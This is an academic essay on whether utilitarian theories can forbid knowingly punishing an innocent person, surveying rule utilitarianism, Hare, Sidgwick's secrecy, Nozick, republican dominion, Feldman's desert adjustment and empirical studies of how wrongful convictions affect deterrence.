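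The argument works if only compliance matters. Once we count teaching and misuse, every exception has a cost. Let $f$ be the number of times the exceptional circumstances arise in a generation, $g$ the net good that framing does each time, $t$ the cost of teaching the exception, and $m$ the harm from misuse and public worry. Adding the exception improves the rule only if

$$fg > t + m.$$

If the circumstances arise once in a generation and framing would then save four lives on balance, even a little misuse of the exception is enough to keep it out of the best rule. Rule utilitarianism therefore doesn't collapse into act utilitarianism. But the inequality also shows that the innocent person's protection depends on useful frame-ups being rare and judges being bad at identifying them. If either fact changed enough, the best rule would include the exception.

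Brad Hooker makes some of this dependence explicit in his version. *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions* (Woollard, 2022) quotes his formula, which says that the right code is the one with the highest expected value if the overwhelming majority of each new generation internalised it. He measures value by well-being, with some priority for the worst off, so his theory is not strictly utilitarian. He also excludes generations after any development that makes complex or demanding codes much easier to teach.

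Smart also raised an objection he called "rule worship". The only reason for the strict rule is that accepting it does good, but when a judge knows he is in circumstances C, obeying it means four people die. *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism* explains why this looks inconsistent: the theory values rules only for the good they do, yet it requires some acts that do less good than the alternatives. Replying that the rule is the best one for everybody doesn't help, because the judge is deciding whether to hang this man, not choosing a rule for everybody.

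Hooker's answer depends on how one argues for the theory. In *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism*, he considers the argument that, because morality exists to produce good consequences, we should accept whichever moral theory would do the most good if people accepted it. He finds three weaknesses in this argument, the most damaging being that a theory might be useful to believe without being correct. He also considers starting from our most confident moral convictions and looking for a principle that explains them and justifies them impartially. Rule-consequentialism implies that murder can be wrong even when it does somewhat more good than not murdering, and Hooker counts this agreement with common conviction in its favour. Someone who reaches the theory this way never assumed that people must always do the most good, so they can consistently tell the judge to obey the rule.

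I think this answers the charge of inconsistency, but it makes the theory less useful against Smart. The theory now rests partly on the conviction that framing is wrong even when it does good, so it can't give that conviction independent support. Hooker still offers an explanation of why framing is wrong that doesn't mention desert.

### When obeying the rule would cause a disaster

Hooker's code also lets people break its rules to avert disaster, as *Inconsistency and the Theoretical Commitments of Hooker's Rule-Consequentialism* notes. The inequality above shows why, since $g$ is enormous in a disaster and "prevent disasters" is easy to teach. The five deaths in Foot's story are probably too few to count as a disaster, but the hundreds in McCloskey's may be enough.

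Woollard examines whether the clause is vague. If it has a precise threshold, a single extra hostage could turn a forbidden hanging into a permitted one. If it doesn't, the code won't settle what the judge should do in a range of cases. Threshold deontologists face the same difficulty. The difficulty is worse in the mob case than in a flood or an epidemic, because the rioters decide how many people to threaten. If they know that judges will give way to prevent 300 deaths but not five, they have a reason to threaten 300 people.

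A rule utilitarian could use this to argue that the disaster clause should never cover framing. Officials could break promises, lie or seize property to prevent a catastrophe, but could never execute someone they knew to be innocent. That rule is sensible for dealing with mobs, but it is hard to believe that a code with no exception would have the best expected effects if the disaster were the destruction of a whole country. Rule utilitarianism can therefore imply that framing an innocent person is wrong even when it would save several lives, but it may not imply this when far more lives are at stake.

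### Hare's trained judge

R. M. Hare kept the act utilitarian standard of rightness and treated rules as a way to train people. *Richard Hare*, a profile on utilitarianism.net, explains that he distinguished two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles that their upbringing has tied to strong feelings. At the critical level, they choose those principles, and settle conflicts between them, by asking what would be best for everyone affected. Hare developed this distinction in papers and lectures of the 1970s and in his book *Moral Thinking* (1981).

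Hare's 1978 lecture describes two imaginary characters. The "archangel" has superhuman knowledge, thinks instantly and has no human weaknesses, so he can always work out the best act and needs no intuitive principles. The "prole", named after the lower class in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, can't think critically at all and has to learn his principles from others. Real people resemble both to some extent. Like Smart, Hare distinguished the right act, which for him is the one an archangel would choose, from the rational act.

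Hare compared choosing a principle to deciding whether to wear a seat belt. If belts reduce the risk of injury in 95% of severe collisions and increase it in 5%, a driver should always wear one, because he can't know which kind of collision he will have. Similarly, a judge usually can't tell whether framing an innocent person will be useful or disastrous. He may also "cook" his reasoning, in Hare's word, by persuading himself that what suits him is best for everyone, and a mob outside the courthouse gives him a strong motive to do so.

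A well-trained judge needs more than a rule of thumb. An engineer can drop a rule of thumb without guilt, but Hare thought that a well-brought-up person would feel guilty even about lying to border guards to smuggle a woman out of East Germany. A judge can't suppress such feelings on the one occasion when they do harm. *Inconsistency and the Theoretical Commitments of Hooker's Rule-Consequentialism* describes an official who has the best character by consequentialist standards and therefore can't bring himself to cause an innocent person's death, even when doing so would have the best consequences. A judge who could easily cause such a death would be more dangerous in other cases.

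Yet Hare can't say that this judge is right to refuse in the stipulated case. An archangel would hang the man, knowing that the hanging saves five people and that nobody will ever find out. The judge's refusal is therefore a mistake, however good the training that produced it. Similarly, in the seat belt example, a driver whose belt traps him in a burning car was following the best policy, but he would have done better without the belt on that occasion. If the judge *knows* the stipulated facts, he can't even say that refusing was the act most likely to be right.

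Hare mocked the example of a sheriff who knows, "do not ask me how", that the truth will never come out. He thought that critics could always set well-brought-up people against utilitarianism by describing an unusual case, because a good upbringing teaches principles that suit ordinary cases. (The legal scholar Adam Kolber later similarly treated intuitions about punishment as shortcuts.) In the unusual case, Hare said, we would accept the utilitarian conclusion "only with the greatest repugnance". His account plausibly explains the repugnance, but it doesn't show that the repugnance is misplaced in the unusual case, because people would need the same upbringing if framing an innocent person were always wrong.

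Hare held that when two intuitive principles conflict, only critical thinking can decide between them. The judge in the mob case faces such a conflict, because he has learned both not to kill innocent people and to protect people from being massacred. Under Hare's method, he must therefore turn to critical thinking in the very case where the prohibition was supposed to hold. McDonough (1992), in *Moral Rules, Utilitarianism and Schizophrenic Moral Education*, argued that everyday principles must conflict much more often than Hare supposed.

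Hare's example of a good man in such a conflict is the naval commander in the film *The Cruel Sea*, who must either drop depth charges that will kill shipwrecked men in the water or let an enemy submarine escape and sink more ships. He drops them and suffers terribly, and Hare says we would think worse of him if he didn't suffer. On this model, the good judge hangs the innocent man and is tormented by it. Hare could reply that a judge should know how little he can trust his own calculations with a mob outside. That gives a real judge a good reason to refuse, but it shows only that refusing is rational.

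Act utilitarians also have to judge blame separately from the act being blamed, because blaming has effects of its own. It might be best to condemn a judge who rightly framed someone, and to praise one who wrongly refused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it paradoxical for a theory to require blaming someone who did what it required. This is not a contradiction, since an act can be right even if blaming it is useful. But the public would be condemning the judge for breaking a prohibition that, according to the theory, he was right to break.

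### Acts that are right only in secret

If citizens learned that their judges thought framing was sometimes right, they would lose some of the security the prohibition gives them. A utilitarian who accepts Hare's view therefore has a reason to keep part of it secret. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick had already drawn this conclusion in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874). In a passage reproduced on a Pomona College page, he accepted that an act that would otherwise be wrong may be right if done in secret, and added that this opinion "should itself be kept comparatively secret". He thought a utilitarian might want most people to reject some utilitarian conclusions, because the calculations are so vague and complex that people would probably misuse them.

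Bernard Williams called this "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors. De Lazari-Radek and Singer defended Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), arguing that consequentialism seems to imply that it is sometimes right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly or to advocate in public. Sidgwick distinguished "enlightened utilitarians", who can live by refined rules with exceptions, from the rest of the community (de Lazari-Radek and Singer 2013, *Konsekwencjalizm i tajemnica*, the Polish version of the paper).

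They are right about what the theory implies. If an act's effects depend on who finds out about it, and acts are judged by their effects, then the same act must sometimes be right when done secretly and wrong when done openly. A concealed frame-up is one such act.

In his reply, *Publicity in morality* (2010), Hooker acknowledged that de Lazari-Radek and Singer see strong reasons for openness in most circumstances. But he pointed out that, on standard act-consequentialism, an act may be right even if it would be wrong to advocate it openly or even recommend it in private. The judge may then be right to frame someone but wrong to advise a colleague to do the same. Hooker's own theory avoids this, because an exception known only to a few officials can't belong to a code that nearly everyone has internalised.

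Cholbi (2020), in *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality*, calls a moral theory esoteric if its truth would give some people sufficient reason not to believe it or rely on it. If act utilitarianism is true, citizens and most judges may have such a reason, since everyone is safer when they believe framing an innocent person is always wrong. Voiron and Puumala (2025), in *Climate Esoteric Morality and the Problem of Inconsequentialism*, ask whether an esoteric morality could help with climate change, where one person's emissions may make no difference and act consequentialism seems to provide no objection to them. Courts are in a similar position, because one undiscovered frame-up may do them no damage, while a general willingness to frame people would do a great deal.

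But people who know that an official holds Sidgwick's view have less reason to trust him. If he promises never to frame anyone, they can't tell whether he means it or merely thinks it useful to say so. The economist Bryan Caplan makes this kind of accusation in *Singer's Noble Lie Revisited*, claiming that Singer tells a "noble lie" by softening what utilitarianism demands. Whether or not the charge is fair, anyone who has publicly defended secrecy will find it hard to refute. Officials therefore have a utilitarian reason not to hold Sidgwick's view at all, though this doesn't show that the view is false.

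Critics can also object that punishment, more than most acts, needs reasons the state can defend in public. A court that convicts a man announces that he committed a crime and condemns him for it. In a concealed frame-up this announcement is false, and the officials can't give their real reason without defeating their purpose. If the state may punish people only for reasons it could honestly give them, it may not frame anyone. This principle doesn't mention desert, and it applies even if a critic stipulates perfect secrecy, because it forbids punishments that depend on secrecy.

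Whether a utilitarian can adopt the principle depends on why it is supposed to be true. If the reason is that open government usually does more good, the stipulated case is an exception. If officials owe people honest reasons whatever the effects, the principle does rule out concealed frame-ups, but it adds a duty that doesn't come from utility. The principle also does less to protect people from open injustice. A state that announced it would imprison villagers for the crimes of a local gunman would be giving its real reason, and a critic would need another principle to explain why that reason is bad.

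### Who could hold the power to frame people?

James Wood Bailey thought that Hare had not done enough to show which rules critical thinking would select. For all Hare had said, it might favour a rule that let doctors kill some patients for their organs. In *Utilitarianism, Institutions, and Justice* (1997), Bailey therefore asked what institutions utilitarians would build in a world he called Imperfectia, where people are often selfish and can't reliably tell who is honest.

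Bailey discusses a man whose organs could save two strangers. The man is assured that the strangers did nothing to cause their illnesses. "Assured by whom?" Bailey asks. The doctor may have taken a bribe or may secretly hate the donor, and a committee could be corrupt or prejudiced. The same question applies to the mob case. Somebody has to certify that the mob will kill, that a hanging will stop it and that nothing else will. If that person is the sheriff, he has a strong interest in ending the trouble quickly.

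Appointing someone to supervise the sheriff doesn't solve the problem, because the supervisor may be corrupt too. Bailey considered putting incorruptible people at the top, but nobody can identify them with certainty, and a post with so much power would attract people willing to fake virtue for twenty years to get it. Several supervisors with overlapping powers would give honest officials more chances to stop abuses, but also dishonest ones more chances to extort money. Bailey preferred a circle in which officials watch one another and the public watches them, since hardly anyone could afford to bribe the whole population.

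The public can do this only if checking on officials takes little effort. Voters can't investigate the motives behind every police search, but a court can easily find out whether the police had a warrant. Bailey thought utilitarians would therefore want firm procedures, even though these can look like rules that ignore consequences.

A power to frame people would break this system. The public can't supervise a power it doesn't know about, and officials who use it must falsify the evidence that other people rely on to check them. These dangers remain when the power is secret, unlike the public fear that Rawls predicted telishment would cause. Bailey wrote that exploiters would find their way into any Government House.

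His account also suggests a utilitarian explanation for Foot's contrast between the tram driver and the judge. Most people would divert a runaway trolley from five workers to one, but would not kill a patient to save five others. Bailey argued that nobody can exploit a willingness to divert trolleys, because such accidents are too rare to plan around, whereas people who could count on other people's organs would have less reason to look after their own. The mob case is more like the transplant, since rioters can plan their threats around what judges will do. This is a good reason not to have a policy of giving in to mobs. It is a weaker reason not to frame someone once, if the rioters take it for an ordinary conviction and it doesn't encourage them to riot again.

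Bailey's argument also concerns powers that an institution grants. McCloskey's sheriff breaks the law once without asking for any such power, and the best institution can only make him likely to be caught. Bailey found it "somewhat disturbing" that utility could recommend one act while good institutions required another, but he gave little or no weight to merely possible cases because he thought unusual circumstances can mislead our intuitions. Still, he doubted that utilitarianism could avoid accepting the bargain in the most extreme of these cases, William James's imagined world in which millions live happily on condition that one lost soul is tortured forever.

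Bailey therefore makes a strong case for ruling out, in practice, any official power to frame people, but not for ruling out every frame-up by a lone official. Hare supports a rule against framing and would train judges never to break it, but he must still call a trained judge's refusal wrong when framing would be best. Sidgwick's view supports a public rule against framing but permits secret breaches of it. Hooker goes furthest, since on his theory a useful frame-up is wrong as well as forbidden to judges, at least when refusing would not lead to disaster. None of them rules out framing the innocent in principle, because each makes the prohibition depend on the effects of acts, rules, training or institutions.

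## Counting wrongful punishment as a worse outcome, 1974–1995

Rule utilitarians and Hare changed what a utilitarian evaluates but kept well-being as the main measure. Another option is to still tell officials to bring about the best available outcome, but change what makes an outcome good. On this proposal, knowingly punishing an innocent person is bad in itself, in addition to the suffering it causes. The resulting theory isn't strictly utilitarian, because it counts something besides well-being. It is still consequentialist in Byas's sense, which includes theories of punishment that aim at public order or personal security instead of utility.

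The change helps with the stipulated case. Suppose framing someone counts as ten deaths on top of the victim's own. Hanging an innocent man to save five hostages then counts as eleven deaths, and refusing counts as five. The judge should therefore refuse even if nobody will ever find out, a result that utilitarians who relied on indirect harm could not get.

### A utilitarianism of rights

The American philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that this way of treating rights is mistaken. If rights violations are bad outcomes, officials should minimise their total, weighted by seriousness. Nozick called this a "utilitarianism of rights". As LibreTexts' *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* summarises his example, it would allow someone to punish a person he knows to be innocent in order to calm a mob that would otherwise violate even more rights. The sum above gave the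 opposite answer only because it left out the wrong the rioters do when they kill.

Judith Jarvis Thomson agreed with Nozick in *Some Ruminations on Rights* (1977) and gave a numerical example. A villain threatens to kill five people unless you kill Charles. Killing Charles would violate one person's right not to be killed instead of five people's, so counting violations as bad only strengthens the case for killing him, yet Thomson thought you surely may not. In her contrasting case, Alfred has a headache and the aspirin belongs to Bert, who doesn't want Alfred to take it. A utilitarian can explain why we shouldn't give Alfred the aspirin by counting the infringement of Bert's right as a bad result. But doing so guarantees that the villain's threat will be a counterexample to his theory, along with the similar case of a sheriff facing a lynch mob.

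A defender might answer that an execution by a court that knows the man is innocent is far worse than a murder by rioters. If it is ten times as bad, the judge should let the five hostages die, though he should still hang the man to save eleven. And no weight, however large, helps when the wrongs he would prevent are also wrongful punishments. Suppose that corrupt police have framed two people for a murder, and both will hang tomorrow. An appeal judge can't expose the police. He can save both prisoners only by fabricating evidence that a third innocent person committed the murder alone. Let $h$ be the suffering that each wrongful hanging causes and $w$ the extra badness of the wrong. Framing the third person costs $h+w$ and refusing costs $2(h+w)$, so framing is better by

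$$2(h+w)-(h+w)=h+w.$$

Raising $w$ strengthens the argument for the frame-up. If $h$ is one life and $w$ is ten, the judge does a net good worth eleven lives by framing someone, and if $w$ is a thousand, the net good is worth 1,001. Ranking wrongful punishment above every other evil, so that no amount of suffering could outweigh it, doesn't rule out the frame-up either, because the frame-up still results in one wrongful punishment rather than two.

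A theory could also add up harms differently. In the revised edition of *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, Samuel Scheffler (1994) discusses T. M. Scanlon's ranking of outcomes, which gives priority to the worst-off people. One outcome is better than another if its worst-off group is less badly off or, when the two groups are equally badly off, if its group is smaller. A man hanged in disgrace as a murderer may be worse off than people killed by rioters. If so, this ranking requires the judge in the mob case to refuse to hang him, however many people the mob threatens. But the three people in the appeal judge's case face the same fate, so under this ranking he should hang one to save the other two.

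Nozick instead treated rights as "side constraints", which limit what people may do in pursuit of any goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains that on this view A may not kill B even if that is the only way to stop W from killing three other people. The appeal judge therefore may not frame anyone. This can seem paradoxical, since someone who thinks violations are terrible might be expected to want fewer of them. But according to the encyclopedia, the paradox assumes that killing is wrong because of its bad results, which Nozick denied. Otsuka (2011), in *Are deontological constraints irrational?*, traces most deontologists' position to the older doctrine that it is objectionable to do evil so that good will come of it.

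Nozick defended side constraints by pointing out that people are separate. Someone who puts up with pain now to avoid worse pain later gets the benefit himself, while the man who hangs gets nothing from the hostages' survival. That is true, but each hostage is also a separate person with only one life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds a gap in the argument at about this point. Even if benefits to other people don't cancel a man's loss, it doesn't follow that whoever imposes the loss wrongs him. Nozick also left open whether officials might override a constraint to avoid "catastrophic moral horror". Side constraints would protect the innocent without any appeal to desert, but a theory that includes them no longer requires officials to bring about the best outcome.

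### Dominion

The criminologist John Braithwaite and the philosopher Philip Pettit kept that requirement and looked for a good that scapegoating would nearly always damage. In *Not Just Deserts* (1990), and again in *Republican Criminology and Victim Advocacy* (1994), they proposed that criminal justice should promote freedom in an old republican sense, which they called dominion. A person has dominion if nobody else, including the state, has the power to interfere in her life at will and with impunity, and if public safeguards make this plain. A shopkeeper lacks dominion if the police could jail her whenever they liked, even if they leave her alone.

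They held that this goal could not make scapegoating look legitimate, whereas utilitarianism seems to in the case of the sheriff. If people even suspect that an official might scapegoat someone, they lose the visible assurance that nobody holds arbitrary power over them. A utilitarian can count suspicion too, but only so far as it makes people unhappy or changes how they behave.

The difference matters in practice because suspicion is more common than discovery. Suppose a frame-up would save five lives, take one, and carry a 0.5% risk of a discovery as bad as 400 deaths. Its expected harm is equivalent to three deaths, fewer than the five it prevents, so it passes the utilitarian test. If there is also a 10% chance of a lasting rumour that officials frame people, and the loss of public assurance would be as bad as 30 deaths, the expected harm rises to six deaths and the sheriff should refuse.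 If the rumour bothered hardly anyone, a utilitarian could not count most of that added harm.

Secrecy also has a different effect in this theory. McCloskey's stipulation of secrecy helped the utilitarian case for framing, but an official who can frame people without any risk of exposure has the power to interfere with impunity that dominion excludes. Everyone he could frame already lacks dominion, even if they feel safe. Braithwaite and Pettit therefore have a strong reason to want review and appeal procedures that would prevent any official from having this power, even if nobody is afraid.

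But it doesn't give the sheriff a reason to refuse, because he has the power whether or not he uses it. If he refuses today, he could still frame someone tomorrow, so the townspeople are no more secure. His choice does affect how many people fall victim to arbitrary power. There is one victim if he frames the man and five if he refuses, because the rioters who would kill them are also interfering at will. If the framing is fully concealed, public assurance is the same either way. The sheriff therefore protects more dominion by framing the man, as Nozick's argument predicts.

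Braithwaite and Pettit could reply that dominion is a goal for designing institutions and policies, and that sheriffs shouldn't pursue it case by case. This reply is much like Bailey's and has the same limit. No well-designed system would authorise the frame-up, but it remains unclear why a sheriff should follow the rules when secretly breaking them once would protect more dominion.

Scheingold, Olson and Pershing doubted the claim about suspicion, arguing that average citizens don't worry about arbitrary power over pariahs because they can't imagine being one. Braithwaite and Pettit answered that many young people and black Australians felt acutely insecure about the powers of criminal justice, as had gay Australians not long before and German and Japanese Australians during the war. This reply applies to McCloskey's town, where white residents might feel safe from a sheriff who frames black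 men. The black residents' loss of dominion counts even if the white majority doesn't care about it. But the goal is to maximize dominion across society as a whole, so a large enough gain for the majority could still outweigh that loss.

Ashworth and von Hirsch, in *Desert and the Three Rs* (1993), objected that a policy of maximising dominion supplies no adequate constraints of fairness. Crime reduces dominion too, and they thought the aim of assuring people of their safety might favour aggressive crime control. In their 1994 restatement, Braithwaite and Pettit said that a sentence should make up only for the damage done by the offender's crime, which seems to firmly rule out sentencing an innocent man, since he has committed no crime. But they also said that courts must never exceed the upper limits on sentences because doing so would endanger everyone's dominion. That reason depends on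 the effects of exceeding the limits, and a breach that nobody notices might not have those effects.

### Adjusting well-being for desert

Ghosh, in *Applying Pettit’s Republican Liberty to Criminal Justice and Judicial Decision-Making*, argues that the republican theory needs other values, including desert, and suggests understanding them consequentially. Fred Feldman published a proposal of this kind for utilitarianism in 1995. In the reprinted essay, *Adjusting utility for justice*, Feldman (1997) called the objection from justice the most profound moral objection to act utilitarianism. He illustrated it with two groups. The Haves enjoy great pleasure from goods they stole, and treat their victims cruelly. The Have Nots, who rightfully own those goods, have suffered all their lives and remain decent to everyone. If giving some extra goods to either group would produce the same total pleasure,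 an act utilitarian has no reason to prefer the Have Nots.

Feldman proposed adjusting the value of each pleasure and pain according to how far the person who receives it deserves it. We should still make the world as good as we can, but a world in which people get what they deserve is better than one with the same pleasures and pains in which they don't. If hanging a murderer and hanging an innocent man would deter the same crimes and cause the same suffering, an act utilitarian is indifferent between them, but on Feldman's view hanging the innocent man is worse.

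The adjustment helps much less in the mob case. Suppose an undeserved death counts three times as much as a deserved one. The framed man's death then counts as three, but the hostages don't deserve to die either, so their five deaths count as fifteen and the judge should still hang him. Even if the hostages were murderers who deserved to die, their deaths would count as five against his three, and the judge should hang him. If there were only two such hostages, their deaths would count as two against his three, so the judge should refuse, although without the adjustment two deaths would outweigh one. Cooley (2000), in *Readjusting Utility for Justice*, concluded that Feldman's theories may avoid the exact counterexamples that trouble other utilitarians but remain open to versions of them.

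Critics also disagreed with Feldman about how the adjustment should work. *Ambiguities in Feldman's Desert-adjusted Values* distinguishes three readings, on which the theory measures how well a person's treatment fits what he deserves, how much merit he has, or some combination of the two. It rejects all three. On the merit reading, framing an innocent scoundrel could be less bad than framing an innocent saint, although neither committed the crime.

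Even if Feldman could solve these problems, he would not have shown how to protect the innocent without desert. His theory includes the premise that the man doesn't deserve to hang, which nobody could discover by measuring people's happiness. A retributivist can refuse to punish the man on that premise alone. Feldman acknowledged that his proposal raises the question of what makes people deserve things. In a later essay, *Desert* (1997), he denied that desert always depends on actions a person is responsible for. To protect the innocent, he would therefore need to add that people can deserve *punishment* only through their own wrongdoing, which is close to what negative retributivists say.

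*Justicized consequentialism* also argues that theories like Feldman's block the objection from justice only by presupposing deontological constraints. On this account, we can't explain why an unjust outcome is bad without relying on claims about how people ought to treat each other. Feldman might answer that undeserved suffering is bad even when nobody causes it, as when a kind person falls ill. That is plausible, but then the hostages' undeserved deaths are bad in the same way as the framed man's, and there are five of them. If he says instead that the suffering is worse when a court inflicts it, he has to explain why, and the natural explanation is that courts ought not to punish people who don't deserve it.

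### Valuing outcomes from the agent's standpoint

All these theories rank outcomes the same way for everyone, so the appeal judge has to regard a frame-up of his own as no worse than each of the two by the police. Some consequentialists instead let each agent rank outcomes from his own standpoint, an idea the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen defended in the 1980s. The judge may then think it worse for him to frame one person than for the police to frame two. If he counts his own frame-up as ten and each of theirs as one, he compares ten with two and refuses, which still brings about the best outcome by his own ranking.

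New cases require more elaborate weights. Suppose the judge knows that he will give in to blackmail and frame two people next month unless he frames one today. All three frame-ups would be his own, so today's counts as ten and next month's two count as twenty, and he frames someone today. To forbid this, the theory must give extra weight to what he does *now*. A theorist can keep adjusting the weights until they forbid every frame-up, but the weights then can't explain the prohibition, because he used it to choose them.

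Scheffler made a similar complaint about the claim, which he associated with Foot among others, that the duty not to harm is stronger than the duty to prevent harm. He thought that without an independent account of why it is stronger, the claim adds little to the rule that we must not commit one harm to prevent five. He would let people give their own projects and interests more weight than an impersonal ranking would. This permission would allow a judge, within limits, to decline to produce the best outcome, but it would never forbid him to produce it, so a judge who chose to frame the man would do nothing wrong.

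Ranking outcomes from the agent's standpoint does yield a prohibition, but it gives up the impartiality that utilitarians started with. The appeal judge now gives less weight to the wrong done to the two prisoners because someone else is doing it. An onlooker who has framed nobody should still prefer one frame-up to two, so he ought to hope that the judge will frame someone, even though the judge is forbidden to. A defender can accept this, since two people can have different aims without contradiction. But he can no longer join Smart in complaining that anyone who refuses to frame an innocent man is choosing the greater misery, because a judge who follows the defender's own theory is also choosing it, by an impartial count.

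## What is known about the indirect harms, 1986–2026

Utilitarians who rule out frame-ups in practice predict that framing will weaken deterrence, leave dangerous people free and, because people will find out, damage trust in the courts. Economists and criminologists have studied all of these predictions since the 1980s, but most of their work concerns wrongful convictions in general, and nobody knows what share of those are deliberate frame-ups.

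### Does convicting the innocent weaken deterrence?

Economists measure deterrence by the quantity $(p-q)S$ used above for Carritt's crime wave, where $p$ and $q$ are a person's chances of punishment if he offends and if he doesn't. Suppose the sentence $S$ is ten years, and he puts the chances at 30% and 1%. On average, committing the crime costs him

$$(0.30-0.01)\times 10 = 2.9 \text{ years}.$$

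Suppose a man thinks he has a 30% chance of going to prison for ten years if he commits a crime and a 1% chance if he stays honest. Committing the crime then adds 2.9 years to his expected time in prison. If everyone learns that the police frame people, and he raises the 1% to 5%, the crime adds only 2.5 years, and the law deters him less. A concealed frame-up leaves the 1% unchanged. If it persuades him that the police are catching more criminals, and he raises the 30% to 35%, the crime adds 3.4 years, and the law deters him more.

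According to Rizzolli and Stanca's *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (2012), the economist Isaac Ehrlich argued in 1982 that poorly informed offenders may mistake a rise in wrongful convictions for a fall in the number of guilty people who escape conviction.

A rise from 1% to 5% is also far more than occasional framing could produce across a whole country. In *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?* (2004, published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 2006), Lando considers a country with five murders a year for every 100,000 people. Even if its courts picked culprits at random, an innocent person's risk would be only five in 100,000. For a ten-year sentence, that risk would reduce the expected difference by a little over four hours. Lando allows that some people face a higher risk, such as those with criminal records. A figure like 5% might be realistic for them, and they may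 be the people the law most needs to deter.

The main dispute is whether wrongful convictions lower deterrence at all. Ivan Png argued in 1986 that convicting one more innocent person reduces deterrence as much as letting one more guilty person go. Garoupa and Rizzolli illustrate his reasoning with a $50 fine in *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence* (2012). If courts convict half of all offenders, the expected fine is $25, which deters anyone who would gain less than that from the offence. If courts also fine one innocent person in ten, people who obey the law face an expected fine of $5, so the fine deters only those who would gain less than $20.

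Lando objected that this works only for what he called mistakes about the act, in which a court punishes somebody for an offence that never happened. A faulty speed camera, for example, penalises drivers who kept to the limit, so drivers gain less by slowing down. In a mistake about identity, a real crime has taken place and the court convicts the wrong person. A man who robs a bank is still at risk of being convicted of someone else's robbery, so that risk costs the honest and the dishonest the same $5, and the threshold returns to $25.

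Everyone outside the plot would see the hanging in the mob case as the correct punishment for a real murder, and if they later learned the truth, it would count as a case of mistaken identity. Planting drugs on a man, by contrast, fabricates the crime itself, so Png's argument applies to it.

Garoupa and Rizzolli replied that when a court convicts the wrong person of a real crime, the offender goes free. In their example, if everybody has a 10% chance of being convicted of someone else's offence, an offender's chance of being convicted of his own might fall from 50% to 40%. The threshold is then $20 again, as Png said.

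This is a good reply when the police would otherwise have caught the offender. But the model assumes that wrongful convictions and escapes by the guilty rise and fall together, and they need not. Where half of all offenders escape anyway, a court can convict an innocent man of an unsolved crime without letting a guilty one go. In Carritt's story the police catch nobody, so framing someone can't reduce the chance of catching a real culprit.

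Lando considered whether wrongful convictions help real offenders escape punishment by ending investigations, and thought the effect small. He assumed that there is one wrongful conviction for every ten crimes, which he considered very high for most serious crime, and that avoiding it would lead to the real offender 30% of the time. Eliminating every wrongful conviction would then raise an offender's chance of punishment by only three percentage points. He made an exception for an offender who frames someone else and expects the conviction to protect him. A murderer could expect similar protection in a town whose sheriff was known to punish innocent suspects to pacify mobs.

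The dispute continues. Mungan (2017), in *Wrongful Convictions, Deterrence, and Stigma Dilution*, found no consensus among economists and suggested that frequent wrongful convictions may also make a criminal record less meaningful and so less shameful. This effect also requires people to know that wrongful convictions are frequent.

Lando concluded that society must have reasons other than deterrence for wanting so strongly to avoid convicting the innocent. He suggested that one was unfairness. Another, which he called narrowly utilitarian, was that harming a person is pointless when it deters nobody. A utilitarian can't use that second reason against a frame-up that does deter people.

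### An experiment with thieves

Data on real crime can't easily settle the question because official conviction counts don't separate correct convictions from wrongful ones. Rizzolli and Stanca therefore ran a game with 192 students at the University of Milan–Bicocca. A player, who usually started with €10, could steal €10 from another student, and the rules then imposed a €10 fine on some players. The instructions used the word "steal".

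In the first study, 48 students made a choice under each set of rules. When all thieves and no honest players were fined, 29.2% stole. When half the thieves escaped the fine, 81.3% stole. When all thieves were fined but so were half the honest players, 86.5% stole. When there was a 25% risk of each error, 77.1% stole.

In the second study, 144 new students made a single choice each, divided equally among four sets of rules.

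| Player starts with | Error in the rules | Share who stole |
|---|---|---|
| €10 | Half of thieves escape the fine | 75.0% |
| €10 | Half of honest players pay the fine | 91.7% |
| €0 | Half of thieves escape the fine | 94.4% |
| €20 | Half of honest players pay the fine | 77.8% |

The first two rows suggest that punishing the innocent damages deterrence more than letting the guilty go, but the other two suggest a different explanation. Under the rules in the second row, an honest player may leave with nothing, while a thief is sure of €10. In the third row, too, players get either €10 or nothing. In the first and fourth rows they get either €20 or €10, and an extra €10 matters less to someone who already has €10. Once Rizzolli and Stanca allowed for this, the type of error made no significant difference.

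They had also considered whether punishing people who obey a rule might take away the rule's power to guide them, but found no sign of this. The result doesn't help a utilitarian who hopes that injustice weakens obedience beyond its effect on the odds of punishment.

The experiment may exaggerate how much errors matter because the fine equalled the amount stolen. Under perfect enforcement, theft left a player exactly as well off as honesty, so any error made theft profitable. A burglar who risks years in prison for a television stands to lose far more than he gains, so errors may affect his choice less. However, *Do Wrongfully Convicted Defendants Receive Higher Punishments?* (Sarel, 2020) cites later evidence from outside the laboratory that wrongful convictions reduce deterrence.

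The players also knew the exact odds, so the experiment tests open, random punishment of the kind Bentham condemned. To imitate a concealed frame-up, the experimenters would have had to tell players that no honest person would be fined, then secretly fine some. Those secret fines could not have changed how many players stole, because the players chose before they learned of any fine.

Sarel notes that most models assume innocent and guilty people receive the same sentence, though judges may be more lenient when they have doubts. He found in American data that people whom courts later exonerated had received lighter sentences than others convicted. Such leniency would reduce the damage that wrongful convictions do to deterrence. Among the exonerated, however, sentences rose with the strength of the evidence against them. People who are framed face strong evidence, so they may not benefit from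 a judge's doubts.

### Crimes by the offenders who stay free

Keeping the punishment of an innocent person secret does not stop the real criminal from offending again. In *The criminal costs of wrongful convictions*, Norris, Acker and colleagues (2020) examined cases in which DNA cleared an innocent person and identified the guilty one. They found 109 real offenders, 102 of whom had committed further crimes. These 337 offences included 94 sex offences and 43 related to homicide. Extrapolating from these cases, they estimate that a single year's wrong-person convictions may lead to more than 41,000 additional crimes.

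In *The Mayhem of Wrongful Liberty*, Baumgartner, Grigg and colleagues (2018) looked for crimes that offenders in North Carolina committed after someone else was convicted in their place. Of the state's 36 recent exonerations, they identified nine in which a court later convicted the real offender. Ronald Cotton went to prison for two rapes, and the man who had committed them raped six more women before the police arrested him.

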